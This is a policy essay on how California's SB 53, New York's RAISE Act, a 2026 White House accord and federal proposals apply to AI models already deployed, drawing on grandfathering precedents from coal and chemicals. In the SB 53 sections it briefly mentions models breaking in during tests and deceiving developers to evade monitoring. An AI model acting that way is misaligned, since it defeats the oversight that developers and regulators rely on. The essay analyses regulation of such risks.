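Some evidence suggests that companies prepare for rules that don't yet exist. Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994*, found that the 1970 Act caused large and lasting falls in output and productivity, but only at power plants that had opened before 1963. Congress had passed a much weaker clean air law in 1963, which signaled that stricter rules might follow, and utilities that built plants after that seem to have prepared for them.

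#### Reliance

A defender of exemptions can answer that some rules can't be foreseen. If nobody in 2018 could have guessed what a 2027 law would require of a language model, refusing relief wouldn't have improved anyone's decisions in 2018. It would only shift a loss onto developers who hadn't been careless. If investors fear that any asset may become illegal without warning, they may also not build useful things. Bialek and colleagues accept that treating old plants more leniently reduces this uncertainty and can sometimes be fair or efficient.

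This reply is convincing for the earliest investments but less so once a bill is public, as with high-risk AI systems first sold in late 2027. Kaplow's point about shareholders is also weaker for a small company whose founders have put everything into one product. That supports giving small firms more time, but not a general exemption.

#### Political feasibility

Legislators may also need to exempt what already exists in order to pass any law. Existing plants have owners, workers and local politicians who will fight for them, while unbuilt plants have few defenders. *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), a discussion of a book by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, traces the Clean Air Act's exemption to political compromises of this kind. If Congress had insisted on scrubbers for every old boiler, it might have failed to pass limits on new ones.

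That could justify the original bargain, but not how long the exemption lasted. Companies with exempt plants benefit from strict rules for newcomers, so they have a reason to defend the exemption long after the law has passed. In 1977, legislators who believed boilers lasted 30 years could have written a 30-year limit into the law. By their own estimate, the limit would have cost owners almost nothing, and it would have ended the exemption in 2007.

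### Where AI models differ

AI models go out of date much faster than boilers. Mistral AI hosted Mistral Small 3.1 for about eight and a half months, while getting a permit for a new coal boiler took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014. Regulators conducting a case-by-case review on the scale of the FDA's would still be reviewing models long after their developers had retired them. The coal precedent better fits products built on models, such as hiring tools, which may stay in use for years.

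Under a cost test like the NRC's, an expensive improvement is also hard to justify for a model with only six months of use left, unless it has a great many users or could do very serious harm. But a basic level of safety required regardless of cost, like the NRC's adequate protection standard, would cover the model for as long as it is in use.

A developer can also copy a model almost for free. An exempt boiler's size limited its output, even if a utility ran it all year, but an exempt model can run on one server this month and 10,000 the next. Models are more like chemicals in this respect, because the 1976 exemption covered a substance in whatever quantity anyone later produced. The AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems likewise extends to later copies of the same type. A legislature could limit this expansion by exempting only existing customers, or by ending the exemption if use grows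 beyond a set level.

Retrofitting is often far cheaper for a hosted model than for a power plant. A utility has to install a scrubber at each boiler, whereas the provider of a hosted model can add one filter that covers every customer the same day. This weakens the case for long grace periods to add filters, monitoring and limits on use, but not for long grace periods to retrain. "Until modified" is also a poor test for when a model's exemption should end, because a provider can change its model every few weeks, while the owner of a coal plant may plan a major project once in several years. Ending the exemption at each small update would make it nearly worthless, but letting it survive every update would give it the same weakness as the European Commission's broad definition of a model.

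A developer's updates don't reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and those copies don't wear out like a boiler or get used up like a chemical.

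## Frontier safety laws and models already deployed

A frontier model can become more dangerous after its release even if nobody changes its weights, because users discover better prompts and companies connect it to software tools that its developer never tested. American frontier safety laws only partly address this. Some duties apply to a developer for as long as it has frontier models, but others arise only when it releases something new, so they may not apply to a model that is already available.

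### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large" frontier developer and has heavier duties.

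A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

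The framework has to cover the developer's frontier models, with no exception for those released before 2026. Retiring a model doesn't end the duty completely, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, and the framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft.

By contrast, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments. The requirement therefore applied to a model first offered in January 2026 but not to an identical one first offered in December 2025. Developers had little reason to rush a release to avoid it, because a system card, which many already publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement.

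SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model meets that description, so a company that updates an old model every month largely sets its own test for when it must issue a report.

Two other duties apply regardless of a model's age. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

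However, the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured, so the break-ins by several companies' models during tests in 2026 probably would not have qualified on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

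SB 53 relies on civil penalties and has no procedure for suspending a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that SB 53 omits this requirement and the one for annual outside audits.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments replaced much of its text with text from California's law and adopted the same definition of the models covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The definition in the original bill had also required that the computation for a model cost more than $100 million. Whether a developer counts as large now depends on its revenue, as in California, according to Morrison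 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the Act as applying to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. The word "operating" makes it hard to argue that the Act exempts models released before 2027. A company that already follows SB 53 would also gain little by releasing a model in December 2026 to avoid New York's law.

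New York could still end up stricter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services received broad rulemaking and enforcement powers. The department might be able to use them to specify when an updated model needs new disclosures, a decision California leaves to developers.

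### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that any problems found are fixed.

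The accord covers models available before September because monitoring continues during deployment. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

In December the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor will probably start with a company's newest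 models and could take a long time to reach the old ones.

### Proposals for a federal law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlines a possible federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. He rejects a general pause, but the law would let the government block risky training and would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

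The controls on training and on AI research apply to future models, so they would do little about a model that customers already use. Risk assessments and resident evaluators are more relevant to old models. An evaluator with an employee's access could investigate any model the company runs, unless the law limited the job to new releases.

Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model's "release or use", so the power would extend to models already deployed. The government could use this power only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of deaths, injuries or damage above the same thresholds as in SB 53. Independent evaluators would periodically examine the companies and their models,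 and would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, under the draft bill, Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal court. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. This imbalance would be worst for a popular old model, since a shutdown would hurt more customers.

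The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

The main rival in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before a House committee. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical incidents. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or deployment. The largest developers would also undergo ongoing assessments by licensed outside bodies, according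 to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

| Law or proposal | What triggers the duty or power | Effect on a model already deployed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, framework | Having frontier models, for a large developer | Covers it |
| SB 53, transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Misses it until a substantial modification |
| SB 53, incident report | Discovering a critical incident | Covers it |
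| RAISE Act | Mostly as in SB 53 | Mostly as in SB 53, from January 2027 |
| White House accord | Training or deploying frontier models | Covers it, but voluntarily |
| Amodei's outline | Commercial release, training, and use in AI research | Probably covers it for risk assessment only |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation; imminent risk from release or use | Covers it, but a court must agree to block it |
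| FRONTIER Act | New release; ongoing assessment; imminent risk | Covers it, except for the report on new models |

### Capable models below 10²⁶ FLOP

A duty that covers old models is of little use if the law doesn't classify them as frontier models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 don't qualify under SB 53, because they took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that some of them had advanced the frontier.

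Anthropic may well still be a frontier developer, since one larger model is enough to qualify. But the Act's duties to publish a framework and transparency reports and to report incidents all concern frontier models. For smaller models, it only encourages developers to report incidents. Anthropic can publish the same information voluntarily, but a less careful developer with an equally capable model could publish nothing.

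Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, a 2026 model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would match a 2024 model trained with nine times as much, or 3.6 × 10²⁶, but only the 2024 model would count as a frontier model.

As a result, the threshold can cover an older model while excluding newer ones that outperform it. If Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is right, that model remains a frontier model under California law no matter how far it falls behind.

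SB 53 counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that used for the original training. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model in 2025 and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it in 2027, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the improved version would need a transparency report. But the Act doesn't mention computation used for a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learned from, so a developer could transfer much of a frontier model's ability to a model below the threshold.

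California could lower SB 53's training compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, where the EU's presumption of systemic risk starts. This would cover some of the models that SB 53 misses, but also more old models that are no longer especially capable. If the change applied in 2027 to models already on offer, developers would have to include those models in their frameworks immediately, but would not have to publish a transparency report for a model until they modified it.

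SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check. Developers can generally tell in advance if the definition is based on training computation, but this is harder for outsiders to check. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training computation have typically been too high.

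The FRONTIER Act ties coverage to spending on AI research and development, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. This would cover a large company even if it trained its best model cheaply, but could miss a small company that did the same. A test of what a model can do would cover both, and could extend the law to an old model when somebody discovers a new ability in it. However, developers couldn't know the result before training, so such a test works better alongside the other measures than in place of them.

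### A dangerous capability discovered after a year

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and releases it as a hosted model in February 2026. The developer tests the model and finds that it gives little useful help with biological weapons. In February 2027, outside researchers connect the same model, with its weights unchanged, to new agent software, and it can now guide a novice through steps that previously needed an expert.

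SB 53 does not require a new transparency report, since the developer hasn't released or modified anything, or an incident report, because no one has been harmed. The developer must follow its own framework, so if it promised to reassess models when new evidence appeared, it has to do so. If it promised to assess them only before release, it may not have to do anything more until the yearly review, which covers the framework, not each model. It could also weaken a promise, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

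The ban on false statements helps a little. The Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and the developer's 2026 report was honest when it appeared. But the developer would take a much greater legal risk by repeating the report's conclusion to customers after the discovery.

The developer might also dispute that the capability is a catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This defence is fair if the model only repeats a textbook, but much weaker if the model corrects a novice's mistakes at each step, which a textbook can't do.

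Under either federal bill, the government could act before anyone was hurt, but it would have to show an imminent risk. The researchers have shown that an attack is possible, but not that anyone is preparing one. A developer could argue that nothing is imminent until there is evidence of a plot. The government would answer that thousands of people can use the model today and that officials might not discover a plot in time. A law could avoid this dispute by requiring proof of imminent risk only for a complete shutdown, and allowing temporary limits on the dangerous use with less proof.

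#### Hosted and open-weight models

The developer of the hosted model could do much more than one that had published the same weights, and it could start with the least disruptive measures. It could block requests about dangerous pathogens that afternoon, open an exception for vetted laboratories the following week, and train the model to refuse such requests over the following month. If testers still got past these safeguards, it could switch the model off.

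| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Protects every use of the service | Works only where a host adds it |
| Limit to vetted users | Possible for all users | Possible only for new downloads |
| Further training | Replaces the old version | Creates a safer version beside the old one |
| Monitoring for misuse | The provider can see requests | Nobody can see private use |
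| Withdrawal | Ends all use, unless someone stole the weights | Ends downloads from sites that cooperate |

A law can reasonably require the developer of an open-weight model to take down its own copy, warn users, tell the authorities what it knows and publish a safer version, but not to recover every copy. Since recovering every copy is impossible, a fine for failing to do so would in effect punish the original release. If that release was lawful at the time, the fine would raise the same constitutional problems as a retroactive penalty.

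Someone other than the developer can also make a downloaded model dangerous, for example by fine-tuning it on laboratory protocols, using very little computation. SB 53 would probably not treat that person as a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computation the person used. This may mean that neither the original developer nor the person who fine-tuned the model has to report on the dangerous version.

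#### Duties on hosting sites

SB 53 places its duties on developers, so a company that only hosts another developer's model has none. The RAISE Act's duties also seem to fall on developers, even though it mentions models "operating" in the state. If a model is found to be dangerous, though, its host may be able to do more about it than its developer.

Companies that run open-weight models need different rules from sites that only distribute them. A cloud company that runs such a model for customers, as Google Cloud does with Mistral Small 3.1, controls that copy much as a developer controls a hosted model. The law could require it to add a filter or stop the service when an authority gives notice. A site that only distributes the files, such as Hugging Face, can't see how people use them, but it can remove them, preserve evidence for investigators and warn people who downloaded them through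 an account.

A removal duty would be easy to evade if it relied on exact file matches. A site can recognise a file by its digital fingerprint, but the fingerprint changes when someone alters a single weight or saves the weights in a different format. Sites would also need to look for modified versions, and a broad search could lead them to remove harmless models built on the same base. People could also move the files to a foreign site or share them directly.

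Removal could still be worthwhile, because many people won't search for a file that has disappeared from the main sites, and businesses will mostly stop using a model that authorities declare dangerous. But would-be attackers could learn from a public notice which model to look for. An authority could reduce this risk by notifying the main hosts privately before announcing anything, as security researchers warn software companies before publishing a flaw.

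Because recall is so weak, developers need to test models more thoroughly before an open release. A developer should at least check whether others can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. It could also offer the model as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights. This would delay researchers and small companies who need their own copy, and it would have helped in this example only if the delay had lasted a full year. But it would still let the developer catch problems that users find in the first few weeks.

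### Four ways to regulate deployed models

Any rule that treats old models more gently may encourage developers to release new ones before it begins. A developer whose model is nearly ready gains by rushing if

c × T > r,

where c is the yearly cost of complying for that model, T is the number of years of compliance it avoids, and r is the cost of releasing the model too early. If c is $10 million, r is $8 million and the model will be on offer for two years, a permanent exemption saves $20 million and the developer should rush. A six-month grace period saves only $5 million, so it should wait. The incentive is much stronger if the new rule might have kept the model off the market altogether.

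#### Continuing duties

A legislature could require developers to monitor misuse, report incidents and keep their risk assessments current for as long as they offer a model. These duties would apply regardless of when the model was released, so developers would gain nothing by rushing to release it before the law took effect. Courts are also least likely to strike down duties of this kind as retroactive.

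Developers may object that monitoring an old model with few users isn't worth the cost. If monitoring costs $1 million a year and the model earns $600,000, its developer will shut it down, and its customers will have to rebuild their products. But a company can often use one monitoring system for all its models, and the law could require less of models that tests show to be harmless. The law should not exempt models just because they have few users, since a single user could cause a disaster.

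The duty also ends too early for open-weight models. A developer that deletes its download page no longer offers the model, but other people keep using it. A narrower duty to pass on warnings about known dangers could continue after that at little expense.

#### Re-testing when the evidence changes

Under this design, a developer must retest an old model after a defined event, such as a serious incident, a published method that greatly improves the model's performance, or the discovery of a dangerous ability in a similar model. In the biological weapons example, the researchers' results would trigger a new test even though the developer had changed nothing.

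If a danger is equally likely to appear at any time, yearly testing finds it an average of six months after it appears, and testing every six months finds it after three. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have required outside audits twice a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Testing after particular events can shorten the wait to days, but only if someone notices the event.

A developer that must run expensive tests whenever it finds signs of a problem has a reason not to look for them. SB 53 has a mild version of this flaw, since the time limit for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it. Evaluators inside the company would help, as would letting outside researchers trigger a test by sending evidence to a regulator. The regulator would have to reject weak submissions quickly, or competitors could use them to harass each other.

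Releasing a model early would spare the developer only the initial test. If that test costs $3 million and rushing costs the $8 million assumed above, rushing isn't worthwhile unless the developer expects the model to fail. Legislators could remove that exception by requiring a first test of every model still on offer within a few months.

#### Approvals that expire

A stricter law could require companies to get approval to offer a frontier model, with the approval expiring after, say, a year. The main advantage is that the developer would have to show that the model was still acceptably safe, whereas under the federal proposals the government has to prove an imminent danger before it can stop a model. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires approval.

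The obvious danger is that the regulator would fall behind and useful models would become unavailable for reasons unrelated to safety. If approvals continued automatically during a delay, companies could profit from it, as makers of weak drugs did while they waited for hearings. A compromise would extend an approval only if the developer had submitted complete new test results on time.

The amount of review work depends on how many models the law covers. If 40 models needed renewal each year and each review took four evaluators one month, the reviews would take 160 person-months, or about 13 people working full time. That is about a third of the EU AI Office's evaluation unit, so yearly reviews of the most capable models look manageable, but reviewing every modified version would not be.

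Models already available when the law took effect would presumably receive a temporary approval, and the length of that approval would determine how much incentive developers had to rush a release. With a one-year approval, the developer in the example saves $10 million by releasing early, still more than the $8 million cost. A six-month approval would save it only $5 million, removing the reason to rush. When the approval expired, hosts would have to stop offering an open-weight model, but private copies would be unaffected.

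#### A cost test for changes to old models

The fourth design would apply the cost test from the nuclear backfit rule to AI. It would protect developers from expensive demands that achieve little, such as retraining a model they plan to retire next month.

Comparing costs and benefits requires numbers that nobody knows. If a measure costs $10 million and could prevent a $1 billion disaster, it is worthwhile for a model with two years of use left only if it cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by more than half a percentage point. For a model with six months left, it must cut the yearly chance by more than two percentage points. Regulators can't calculate these probabilities from past cases because they have no record of such disasters, and much of the other evidence belongs to the developer. A regulator that has to prove that the benefits exceed the costs will often lose for lack of data,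 as the EPA did with old chemicals.

Supporters could reply that the costs exist whether or not a regulator estimates them. Losing a model harms its customers, and a regulator that ignores this harm may waste its limited staff on trivial improvements. The test could work for such improvements if, as with reactors, it did not apply to a minimum level of safety. That minimum would include blocking expert help with biological weapons but not improving the layout of a safety report.

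This design creates the strongest incentive to rush a release before the cut-off. A new model would have to meet every requirement, while a model released the day before the cut-off could avoid any that failed the cost test, possibly for its whole life. In the example, the developer could save nearly $20 million. Legislators could limit this incentive by setting the cut-off at the date they announced the bill.
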